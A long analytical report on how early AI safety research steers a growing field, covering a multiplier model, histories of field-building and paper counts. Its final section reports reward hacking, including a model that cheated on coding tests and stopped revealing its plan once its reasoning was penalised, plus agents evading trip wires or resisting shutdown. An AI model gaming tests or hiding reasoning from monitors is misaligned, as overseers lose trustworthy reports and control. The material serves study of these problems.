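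Arthur also drew conclusions that complicate the multiplier argument. The direction that wins is not necessarily the better one, nobody can predict it from people's preferences, and small policy measures may not be able to reverse it. Increasing returns therefore make early mistakes harder to undo as well as making early steering more powerful.

### What redirected work is worth

Moving people from B to A has no value in itself. It has value if their work in A is more useful than their work in B would have been. For each year,

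value added = redirected share × gain per redirected researcher-year × effort that year.

The gain from redirecting a year of work is its value in the new direction minus its value in the old one, measured in average researcher-years. The multiplier is the total gain over all redirected years divided by the effort spent on the early work. The problem list in the first section, which moved 1% of the later effort out of a dead end, had a gain of 1 per redirected year.

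That example kept the redirected share constant, which is right only under full copying (a = 1). Otherwise the share falls as the field grows. If the early work redirects a share s of the field when it appears, and the field then grows from n to N people, the share still redirected is s × (n/N)^(1−a).

Suppose five people spend a year on a new problem list. When they publish it, the field is doing 100 researcher-years of work a year, and this grows steadily by 25% a year, the low end of estimates of AI safety's growth since 2022. The list moves 5% of the field, or five people, into a better direction with a gain of 0.5. The problem has to be solved in ten years, and the field will do about 3,730 more researcher-years of work by then.

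| Copying share a | Share still redirected after ten years | Researcher-years redirected | Value added | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 186 | 93 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 92 | 46 | 9 |
| 0 | 0.5% | 50 | 25 | 5 |

Even if nobody copies the five people who moved, the multiplier is 5, because they continue in the new direction for ten years and their 50 researcher-years are worth 50% more than they would have been. Anything above 5 comes from newcomers who copy them, directly or indirectly. The copying share therefore changes the multiplier by a factor of nearly four between the worst and best cases, which is less than the uncertainty in the other inputs. For example, few people could say confidently whether a given list would redirect 5% of a field or 0.5%.

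Running the calculation backwards gives the smallest share of the field that the list must redirect to be worth writing. With a gain of 0.5, the list matches direct work by redirecting 0.27% of the field if all newcomers copy, 0.54% if half do, and 1% if none do. In a field of 100 people, 1% is one person.

These figures assume that nobody else would have published an equivalent list. If another group would have done so two years later, only the roughly 250 researcher-years in between count. Under full copying, 5% of those is about 13 researcher-years, which at a gain of 0.5 are worth a little over 6. The multiplier then drops from 19 to about 1.3.

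By the same arithmetic, delaying the list by a few years reduces its benefit only slightly. A growing field does most of its work late, so the first two years contain only 7% of the decade's effort. If the list redirects 5% of the field whenever it appears, writing it two years later still gives a multiplier of 17, and writing it five years later gives 14. Ord argued that correcting a wrong course brings a larger benefit the sooner it happens, and that holds in this model.

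Direction-setting work could be valuable at any time, but early work has a large advantage only if a small field is easier to redirect than a big one. Suppose that a list always moves five people, whatever the size of the field. After five years the field is doing about 305 researcher-years of work annually, so five people are 1.6% of it, and a list published then has a multiplier of 4.6 instead of 19. Whether a small field is easier to redirect probably varies. In a field of 100 people, one document can reach everyone and its writers can talk to most of the readers. A field of 1,000 has more competing agendas and more people with careers invested in them, but it also has conferences, courses and funders through which a good list can spread quickly.

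### What the formula leaves out

The example assumes a positive gain, but the formula also allows a loss. If the list directs people to work that is worse by 0.5, the multiplier under full copying is minus 19. A person who thinks a new direction has a 60% chance of a gain of 0.5 and a 40% chance of an equal loss should expect a gain of 0.1, which lowers the multiplier from 19 to about 3.7. At even odds, the multiplier is zero. The multiplier is therefore very sensitive to judgement about direction, and someone whose judgement is barely better than chance gets little from influence over a large field.

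Early work may have misdirected later effort in AI. According to *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024), early work on symbolic systems, which manipulate explicit symbols by rules, dominated AI research for decades. Its early successes crowded out interest in, and funding for, connectionism, the approach behind today's neural networks. But the paper also notes that the computers of the time were well suited to manipulating symbols. Connectionist research might have made slow progress until better hardware arrived, in which case the loss was smaller than it looks. The hardware also makes it less clear that early researchers steered the field, because newcomers would have had reason to choose symbolic methods whoever had come first.

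Moving effort into the right direction gains less as that direction becomes crowded. Suppose that returns within each direction are logarithmic, and that the ideal split of effort is 60% to A and 40% to B. One more researcher-year in a direction is worth that direction's ideal share divided by its current share. At an even split, a year in A is worth 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and a year in B is worth 0.8, so moving one year from B to A gains 0.4. Once A has 55% of the effort, the gain is about 0.2. At 60% it is zero, and at 65% moving another year into A loses about 0.2.

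A list that was right when it was written can thus do harm later if people keep following it. Whether that happens depends on what newcomers respond to. In Arthur's model, if each extra adopter makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power becomes more expensive because the best dam sites are taken, newcomers switch to the less crowded option and small early events average out. If it took ten earlier researchers to offset a newcomer's natural preference, neither direction could ever lead by more than 11 people. Steering would then achieve almost nothing in the long run, but the field would also correct its own mistakes. The harm comes when a crowded direction becomes less useful to the world but stays attractive to individuals because the mentors, jobs and readers are there.

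The example also assumes the attempt succeeded. Most problem lists, agendas and proposed benchmarks presumably attract no following. If only one attempt in ten redirects 5% of the field and the other nine redirect nobody, the average multiplier is about 1.9 under full copying, 0.9 with a copying share of 0.5, and 0.5 if nobody copies. In the last two cases, the average attempt would do less good than direct work. A fair estimate divides the value of the successes by the researcher-years spent on all the attempts, here 50 rather than 5. The nine failures may have had some value as ordinary research, which would raise the average a little.

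People rarely make this correction, because the failures are hard to find. Someone who looks back from a large research programme to the paper that launched it sees a multiplier of 19 but not the nine papers that launched nothing. In the Pólya urn, hindsight misleads even when there was no influence to find. If a field starts with ten people in each of two directions and every newcomer copies someone already in it, the larger direction has on average about 59% of the people by the time the field reaches 1,021, without anyone steering it there. An observer who knew only the outcome could easily find an early paper in the larger direction and credit it with the difference, or conclude that the larger direction must have been the better one. Arthur warned against the second inference with the example of an island where drivers are free to choose which side of the road to use, and one side eventually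 takes over. He wrote that it would be a mistake to attribute the result to the superiority of that side, when a dog running into the road at the right moment may have decided it.

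## Adoption: whether newcomers take up the early ideas

Early ideas can steer a larger field only if later researchers adopt their concepts, problems or methods. The steering models represent this adoption as the copying share, which nobody has measured for AI safety. Histories of other fields give some idea of when adoption happens, and counts of who writes AI safety papers give an early indication of whether it is happening in this field.

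### How early ideas reach later researchers

The channels differ in how much they change a person's work. Vocabulary is the easiest to adopt, because a researcher can start calling a topic "scalable oversight", the term from *Concrete Problems*, and change nothing else. A problem list can supply the research question. A benchmark, or standard test, sets what counts as progress, as the time-horizon measure did. Shared code lets a newcomer begin with a working experiment, and teaching reaches people before they have chosen a research topic. Early researchers also spread their ideas when they supervise students or move to a company.

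*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and found that they do not add up to a coherent way of measuring safety. With so many benchmarks, the average one cannot have set the direction for much of the field, although a few may have.

Citations are poor evidence of adoption, because a paper can cite an early problem list in its opening paragraph and then carry on with work its writers had already planned. The multiplier depends on whether the paper's question, method or measure would have been different without the early work.

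Citation counts can overstate how much newcomers take up early ideas, especially in large fields. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that large numbers of new papers entrench a field's existing canon rather than replace its central ideas. A proponent of the multiplier argument could take this as evidence that early papers stay central, but some of those citations probably come from habit, as people who need a standard reference use the one everybody else uses.

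Counts can also understate adoption, because researchers stop citing a method once everyone uses it. *A genealogy of AI safety* dates its last separate event for reward modelling (training a model to predict what people will prefer) to 2017, but the work continued to 2025 as RLHF. Research directions in the dataset rarely die out, and other work usually absorbs them.

### Bioethics and the gap that doctors left

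In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, looked for histories that resembled AI safety as it stood in mid-2016. He was mainly interested in fields that philanthropists had deliberately tried to build, and he studied bioethics in the most depth.

For decades, American doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics. From the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, which became public in 1972, raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up full-time and began to call themselves bioethicists. By the time of the government commissions and court cases of the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists had done enough work to pass as the experts, and they influenced laws and rulings that still matter.

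They also took over the teaching of medical ethics. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject. By 1984, 84% of schools did. There had been no market for a textbook before then, so instructors who now needed one turned to *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Later generations of doctors learned to reason from its principles of autonomy, justice, nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and beneficence (doing good), rather than from the American Medical Association's code.

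The book came out of the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which a family foundation paid to set up in 1971. Muehlhauser estimates that bioethics received $10–20 million from philanthropists and other early funders between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without these funders, but says it is hard to know.

The historian Robert Baker, on whom Muehlhauser relies here, blames the American Medical Association for doctors' loss of control over medical ethics. From 1903 through the 1970s, it left individual doctors to interpret its ethical standards for themselves, so the profession had no authoritative position. The new technologies were just as disruptive in Europe, but medical bodies there kept control of medical ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated euthanasia practices with the legal authorities without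 involving bioethicists in any major decision.

This comparison is the most useful part of the case because similar problems arose on both sides of the Atlantic, and the newcomers' ideas gained authority where nobody else was exercising it. But this is one historian's explanation of a difference between whole medical systems, and Muehlhauser warns that his own summary might be substantially wrong.

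In bioethics, the early laws and court decisions have outlasted much of the early philosophy. The early bioethicists leaned towards theology and duty, and were more cautious than doctors about new treatments. Many of their successors are explicitly utilitarian, judging acts by their consequences.

### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics preserves people at low temperature once medicine can no longer sustain them, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Companies preserved only about 250 people in its first half-century. Molecular nanotechnology would use tiny machines to build objects atom by atom. Its creator, Eric Drexler, and a few others have advocated it since the mid-1980s without attracting much funding or scientific attention.

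In Muehlhauser's account, advocates of both ideas wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of cryobiology and chemistry, the neighbouring fields from which they could most naturally have recruited. The established scientists resented the attention and worked to keep the newcomers out. According to a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, changed society bylaws to refuse them membership, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

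The word "nanotechnology" was widely adopted. In 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law that gave the National Nanotechnology Initiative, an existing federal research programme, a basis in statute. Officials largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which is most of what people now call nanotechnology. A count of nanotechnology papers would show a large and growing field, but very little of that work is on Drexler's machines.

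Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether the hostility made much difference. Many scientists doubted that resuscitation or molecular assemblers were feasible at all, and that doubt alone could explain the slow growth.

### When the early ideas are useful to newcomers

Law and economics, the economic analysis of legal rules, spread partly because it helped academics' careers. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, remembered going from an idea to an acceptance by a major law review in four days. He joked that he got tenure for telling bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Henry Manne ran economics seminars for law professors and judges, and by 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. The John M. Olin Foundation later paid for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure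 to follow.

Muehlhauser takes this history from the political scientist Steven Teles, who also describes how a report redirected the conservative legal movement in the United States. Apart from law and economics, the movement's organisations did badly at first. In 1980 Michael Horowitz argued in a report for the Scaife Foundation that, among other things, conservative law firms should organise by issue instead of by region and depend less on business. By the 1990s many conservative foundations had moved their money to organisations that worked this way, and the newer firms had a much better record at the Supreme Court.

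The report needed to persuade only a small group of funders, who could then redirect everyone they paid. But other reports had reached similar conclusions, so the movement might have changed course anyway.

Neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, began with a meeting of 26 people in 1938. When high inflation and unemployment discredited the dominant economic policy in the 1970s, neoliberal ideas were ready for use. Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for their success may be that they benefited large companies and wealthy people, who could pay to spread them. He doubts that the same strategy would work as well for ideas without rich beneficiaries. AI companies gain from safety methods that make their models more useful to customers and lose from proposals to slow development, so newcomers they employ will probably adopt only parts of the early agenda.

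In the cases where adoption went furthest, people needed something the early field had already produced. Medical schools needed a textbook, and young law professors needed something new to publish. The need often came from events outside the early researchers' control, such as a scandal or an economic crisis.

A similar gap separated AI safety from academia. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". The people who cared about it built their own forums, training programmes and sources of funding. Some of the same friction that hurt cryonics followed. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compares academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion.

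None of these histories gives a rate of adoption. Muehlhauser chose cases partly because good sources existed, and a young field that came to nothing usually leaves few histories. He studied every case except bioethics quickly, and he says his impressions of those cases are even more likely to be mistaken than his impressions of bioethics. One of his cases, environmentalism, grew largely without a plan. One of its most important legal tools, the environmental impact statement, came from a vaguely worded 1969 law that the major environmental groups had almost no part in writing.

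### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

Students who haven't yet chosen a subject are relatively easy to steer. Many later researchers already have careers in other fields, and moving them is expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates this cost using data from the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research in two main ways. In open competitions, scientists can propose almost any project. In a request for applications, the agency names a topic and sets money aside for it.

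Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, scored how closely each scientist's earlier work matched each request for applications, then estimated how the chance of applying depended on that similarity and on the money available. More money also attracts more competitors, which discourages applicants, so the model includes the number of competitors each scientist should expect. Leaving this out makes scientists look much less responsive to money than they are.

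The elasticity in the title is the percentage change in similarity that a 1% change in expected funding can bring about. Myers (2023) put it at about 0.1 in the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*. According to the abstract of the 2018 working paper, reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution as *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. A fourfold increase is a rise of 300%, which at an elasticity of 0.1 implies a change in similarity of about 30%.

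Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, gives the example of a small move in which a scientist developing a vaccine switches to a different virus but keeps the same research animal and approach. Closeness to the topic mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity to a request had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

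Some of Myers's results are more encouraging about redirecting a field. The requests seem to have attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. Myers also reports in his slides that the changes of direction persisted, but Dinerstein writes in his summary of the working paper that many scientists returned to their main interests once the award ended. If the slides are right, redirected researchers keep adding to the multiplier for years without further persuasion.

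Switching topics is presumably easier in AI than in medical research, because machine learning experiments are quick, while medical research needs animals, equipment and slowly acquired skills. But the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less often their papers are highly cited. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, scored 37 million papers by how far the journals they cited differed from those their author had cited in the previous three years. Of the papers closest to the author's earlier work, 7.4% were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. The pattern held in 93% of the 154 fields they studied.

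COVID-19 shows that strong enough demand can move scientists to a new topic anyway. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about the pandemic, and scientists in every field moved unusually far from their earlier work to write them. Those who moved furthest still published in less-cited journals. Lab Manager's *Advancing the Science of Science* describes other research, which found that few scientists leave their original focus. Those who do move gradually, and their new interests tend to include favourite topics from earlier in their careers.

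A young field will therefore probably draw most of its established researchers from neighboring fields, and they will probably keep working on their old subjects. It can attract people from more distant fields by restating a problem so that their existing skills apply to it. That may be much of what Amodei and colleagues achieved by turning worries about AI accidents into experiments that machine-learning researchers already knew how to run.

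### Who writes the AI safety papers

The most direct evidence on AI safety comes from a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*. The post used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | Safety papers per 1,000 accepted |
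|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 7.1 |
| 2021 | 31 | 6.6 |
| 2022 | 48 | 9.6 |
| 2023 | 101 | 15.3 |
| 2024 | 370 | 41.5 |
| 2025 | 744 | 60.7 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 83.4 |

The conferences grew from 2,701 accepted papers in 2019 to 11,979 in 2026, but this explains little of the rise in safety papers. If safety's share had stayed at its 2019 level, the conferences would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026.

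The authors then searched the affiliations and acknowledgements in the full texts for safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did. Papers with no such link rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the increase. The search used a fixed list of organisations and, by the authors' estimate, missed around a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change the overall result.

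Most of the growth came from people outside the established safety organisations. They may have adopted those organisations' agenda, and some of the subject matter suggests that they did. There are 55 papers on tests for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, in which a model hides its aims or misleads people, and 164 on scalable oversight. The first two areas started from almost nothing. All three owe a good deal to early discussions of how people might lose control of AI, and it is hard to see where else outsiders would have found them. Some of the 804 papers probably also have closer ties to the early field than the data show, because a doctoral student who found the subject through a reading group may not mention it in the acknowledgements.

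Alternatively, outsiders may have brought their own work, which is now called AI safety. Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safeguards together account for 783 papers, a third of the total. A company that sells a chatbot needs all three, whether or not anyone there worries about catastrophe. Adversarial robustness, already an established subject in machine learning, was the largest area from 2020 to 2022. The language model also assigned the label, so a paper can count as AI safety even if its authors would not have called it that.

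There was plenty of related work to relabel. The definition in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* covers any research on making AI systems do their intended job in real use with minimal adverse side effects. On its *AI safety* page, the organisation counts 11,829 such articles with a US author between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The conference dataset has 585 safety papers for the same years, but it covers only three conferences, so the two totals are not directly comparable. The Observatory's US count grew by only 66% over the period, while the conference count rose about fortyfold. A modest shift in how researchers framed their existing work could account for a good part of the narrower field's growth.

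Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs, is the largest area, with 657 papers, and fits both accounts. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer those workings in detail, tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. In those cases, the academics had the ideas first. But student demand has also drawn some of the same academics into mechanistic interpretability, as Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. If Hendrycks is right, the early field steered people into the area, through jobs and grants more than through argument.

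Newcomers have mostly not taken up the oldest part of the agenda. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, has 27 papers in the conference dataset, though this undercounts the work because much of it appears on forums or as preprints. *A genealogy of AI safety* shows foundations and strategy falling from 67% of the field's events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to join the field, but most of the field now works on something else. Those writings probably had a large effect on the field's growth and a much smaller effect on its research topics.

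In a rough sorting by subject, 15% of the safety papers fall in the areas hardest to explain without the early field: scalable oversight, dangerous-capability tests, monitoring, scheming, agent foundations, control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned) and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give bad traits to study them). Adding interpretability and alignment training, which includes the descendants of RLHF, raises the figure to 63%. A copying share anywhere between 15% and 63% would be defensible on this evidence.

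Hill and colleagues' pivot measure could narrow the range. Outsiders who adopted the early agenda should have moved far from their previous work in their first safety paper, while those who brought their own subject should have moved little.

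## Continuity: whether the early problem is still the problem later

The multiplier argument also depends on continuity between the early problem and the later one. If AI has changed into something an early problem list doesn't describe, newcomers can adopt the list faithfully and still gain nothing from it.

Early work can stay useful as a question, a concept or a technique. A question, such as how to stop a system from gaming its measure of success, stays useful if people still need the answer. A concept stays useful if it still helps people recognise the problem in new systems, and a technique if it still works on those systems. Techniques probably go out of date first, because they depend most on how a system is built.

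In the worked example of steering, a problem list had a multiplier of 19 if every newcomer followed it. If the list is useful for only the first three years, it improves 5% of about 430 researcher-years instead of 5% of 3,730, and the multiplier falls to about 2. If people keep following the outdated list for the other seven years, and each year of their work loses as much value as it gained before, the multiplier becomes minus 14.

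### Hanson's case for waiting

Ord thought that nearsightedness made early research on specific problems less valuable. The economist Robin Hanson took this worry much further in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. He accepted that AI would one day deserve a good deal of effort but thought 2019 was the wrong time for it.

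One reason to wait was that people would know more later. Nobody could yet say how advanced AI would work, how it would fit into the economy or on what terms people would buy it. Another was that money invested now could pay for more work later. A fund that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 130-fold in a century, but only 1.6-fold in ten years.

Hanson also argued that people rarely anticipate problems well without a concrete design. Before a nuclear plant opens, engineers use its plans to work out what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke, and they find failures that may never occur. In a later essay, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he imagined a taxi firm whose AI scheduler stops sending cars to the right places. The firm would soon notice and replace it. He wrote that control of past systems has usually depended on knowing such details.

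Hanson's last reason is the most direct challenge to the multiplier argument. He argued that people should build a field only shortly before they need it. He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. A field of nuclear-conflict studies would have been absurd then, because its members could not have worked out the techniques and would have lacked most of the concepts.

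Hanson did not want the number of researchers to be zero, because somebody has to keep asking whether the time has come. He thought a dozen people could be enough for this, and that 100 would probably be plenty for abstract thinking about what might go wrong. At most about 30 people were researching existential risk from AI in 2015, so he had little reason to object to the size of the early field. He objected more to the large number of enthusiasts around it. He compared them to people who have announced for 50 years that the time for space colonisation has come, and worried that false alarms about AI would make the public ignore a real one.

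### The date behind the case

Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. AI researchers usually said 40 or 50 years, but he trusted these answers less because respondents to the same kind of survey gave dates about twice as far off when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in the past 20 years, and extrapolated from that. He accepted that past progress would stop being a guide if the tools, people or incentives changed.

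By late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI still cannot do every job a person can, but it is now very hard to defend an estimate that reaching that point will take a century or more.

A shorter wait weakens most of Hanson's reasons for delay, because savings have less time to grow and people have less time to learn before acting. His rule about field-building still holds, but it implies an earlier start. In the histories that Snodin and Kinniment studied, new technological fields took a median of 18 years to become self-sustaining. If people needed a working AI safety field by 2025, they should have begun around 2007. If they need one in 2120, they can wait until about 2100. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and the early field was therefore about when the field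 would be needed.

Hanson also argued that technology advances in many small steps, so problems show up in weak systems before they become serious in strong ones. If AI were instead to arrive all at once, at an unknown moment, after an average wait of 200 years, the chance of it arriving next year would be about 0.5%. He agreed that this would be high enough to justify early work. If progress is gradual, the chance of an early surprise is far smaller.

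This part of his case has held up better. The length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, which looks more like steady progress than a single jump. But at that speed, there is little time between the first visible problem and the serious one.

### Replies to Hanson

*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a forum post written soon after the interview, accepts that there will be far more safety work to do once people know what they are building, but denies that there is little to do before then. Its central argument is that if building advanced AI takes N years and making it safe takes N + 5, people who wait for a concrete system will be five years late. Seeing a problem clearly doesn't mean anyone knows how to fix it. The post imagines ten or twenty years of steadily worsening accidents, with each proposed fix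 either failing or making the AI less useful.

According to the post, there are also questions that people could already work on and that further progress in AI would not make much easier. Some don't depend on how AI is designed, such as what kind of world people want after advanced AI arrives, or what it means precisely for an AI to follow norms. Others assume a particular design, such as how to make AI safe if it comes from the reinforcement learning methods of the day, or if it uses algorithms similar to the human brain's. Working on both designs is a reasonable hedge, but much of the work on whichever one doesn't arrive will probably be wasted.

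The questions may not stay equally hard, either. The office robot that Amodei and colleagues imagined in 2016 needed a separate rule for each thing it shouldn't break, such as a vase. A language model has learned enough about vases from its training text to follow a general instruction not to break things. That probably made part of the problem easier without any help from safety researchers.

The post also replies that early research choices determine which kind of AI people eventually build. If a line of research leads to a dangerous kind of AI, the world can more easily agree to avoid it decades before it succeeds than after somebody has published working code. This may be true, but early researchers would have to predict which designs will be dangerous, and Hanson doubted that they could do that without details.

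### Earlier attempts to prepare for distant threats

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for cases in which people took specific action against a severe, complex problem decades ahead, without wide scientific concern, similar past problems to learn from, or feedback on whether their efforts were working. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them out of 10. None was a clear example. The average score was 5.6, and the highest was 7.11, for antibiotic resistance, which Alexander Fleming warned about in 1945. The survey's reference case, the physicist Leó Szilárd, who kept a patent related to nuclear chain reactions secret, scored 7.24.

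The cases mostly fell short because people had acted only a few years ahead, or had received more feedback than the researcher expected. The Swiss, for example, planned their fortified mountain defences while watching which tactics worked in other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggested that either useful feedback is common and AI safety researchers can expect some too, or AI is unusual in providing so little. The scores are rough and subjective, and the lack of clear examples may only mean that few people have tried.

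A forecaster can also identify an important problem but misjudge its effects. According to *How effectively can we plan for future decades?*, the chemist Svante Arrhenius, who predicted global warming, expected it to benefit humanity. Anyone who had acted on his forecast by burning more fossil fuels would have made things worse. Because global warming is still important more than a century later, his mistake would have made such actions more damaging.

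### Two early agendas

AI safety offers a test of continuity because early researchers made opposite bets on which work would stay relevant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Yudkowsky, bet on theory that would apply to almost any advanced AI, while Amodei and colleagues bet on problems that researchers could study in the machine-learning systems of 2016.

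Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and Amodei and colleagues both used the example of a 2002 computer program that was evolving an electronic circuit to keep time. It produced a radio instead, which picked up regular signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing would never be enough for a system smarter than its designers, because such a system could find strategies that nobody had imagined, and that people would also need a formal understanding of what the system was supposed to do. Amodei and colleagues concluded that systems satisfying the letter of an objective but not its intent may be a general problem, and proposed experiments to study it.

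Soares and Fallenstein accepted much of what Hanson would later say about concrete designs, including that most of the work of aligning a real system could not begin before anyone had a working design. They chose problems that nearly any advanced system would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred, and compared their task to the theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer could carry out the full search, but Shannon's solution helped people understand why practical shortcuts work.

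For example, MIRI's researchers studied how an AI could be sure that it can trust a smarter successor it builds. The AI might reason that the successor thinks the way it does and that its own thinking is sound, so the successor's thinking is sound too. But if the AI reasons by formal proof, Gödel's theorems prevent it from proving that its own thinking is sound, because a consistent and sufficiently powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency. The researchers found partial solutions in simplified models.

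The theory was general, but most of its models described agents that reason by explicit logic or calculate ideal decisions. Large neural networks came to dominate AI, and nobody specified how they reason, so a theorem about trust between theorem-proving agents gives their designers little to act on. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) includes a July 2016 note announcing a second agenda, to run in parallel with agent foundations. From 2017 to 2020 MIRI focused on more engineering-heavy research, and in 2024 it parted with its agent-foundations team. Few safety papers at leading machine-learning conferences are about agent foundations.

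The early questions have held up better than the models used to study them. Soares and Fallenstein called an AI "corrigible" if it reasons as though it may be flawed in dangerous ways, and so doesn't resist correction. The simplest version of their problem, the shutdown problem, is to find preferences that make an AI shut down when someone presses a button but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press. This still matters to anyone who runs an AI agent that can copy files and change its own settings, however the agent is built.

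The 2016 list has stayed in use longer. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of its problems into small test environments. Two standard learning algorithms learned to raise the visible reward quite well but, as the paper expected, failed the tests of whether they did what the designer intended, because they had no mechanism for pursuing that intent. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the list and its cleaning robot to explain AI safety, even after the arrival of language models.

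The list also has gaps. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that a 2022 survey widened the scope of AI safety to include monitoring and systemic effects. Amodei and colleagues focused on accidents and put attacks on AI systems and deliberate misuse in a separate list of related problems. A third of the safety papers at the leading conferences are now about adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards, which deal with those dangers.

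Some of the techniques were tied to the systems of the day. To discourage side effects, Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for the difference between the current state of a room and its starting state. Because such a robot would also resist changes made by other people, they suggested comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. Neither version clearly applies to a chatbot that answers questions, but the worry about side effects became relevant again when language models began to act as agents that edit files and run programs.

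### Reward hacking from 2016 to 2025

Reward hacking is the best example of continuity, because researchers described it in some detail in 2016 and companies now report it in their most advanced models.

Amodei and colleagues regarded it as a generalisation of "wireheading", an older theoretical idea in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. They gave six ways in which it can arise:

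- The system sees only part of what matters, so a robot paid for not seeing messes can close its eyes.
- A more complex system has more flaws to exploit, just as a longer program has more bugs.
- A neural network that learns to score behaviour may give absurdly high scores to some strange inputs.
- A measure that tracks success under normal conditions can stop doing so once a system optimises it (Goodhart's law). A robot that earns reward for using cleaning supplies may pour bleach down the drain.
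- A measure can feed on itself. If an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, they become more popular still.
- The reward has to be computed somewhere physical, and a capable agent could tamper with it. If a person gives the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person.

In 2016, the examples came from video games, advertising and evolved circuits. Amodei and colleagues thought designers could usually correct such failures without much harm, but expected them to become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex.

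Nine years later Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) described reward hacking in one of OpenAI's own models, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. During training on programming tasks, the model sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without doing the work. It often wrote out its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could spot it. When the researchers penalised such reasoning, the model kept cheating but mostly stopped writing about it. They recommended against putting strong optimisation pressure on the written reasoning of advanced models.

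The question and the main concept both carried over unchanged. A model's open discussion of a shortcut is a useful sign that it is taking one, but the sign became less reliable once training penalised it. This is Goodhart's law applied to the safety measure. Soares and Fallenstein had predicted something close to this. They doubted that simple penalties for deception would work, because an agent could learn to avoid whatever the penalty defined as deception and carry on deceiving.

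Of the ten remedies that Amodei and colleagues suggested, the "trip wire" has the clearest modern counterpart. A designer deliberately leaves a tempting weakness in place and watches whether the agent exploits it. AI developers now run similar tests, giving a model an opportunity to misbehave and recording whether it does. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it, so passing the test is less reassuring for a stronger model.

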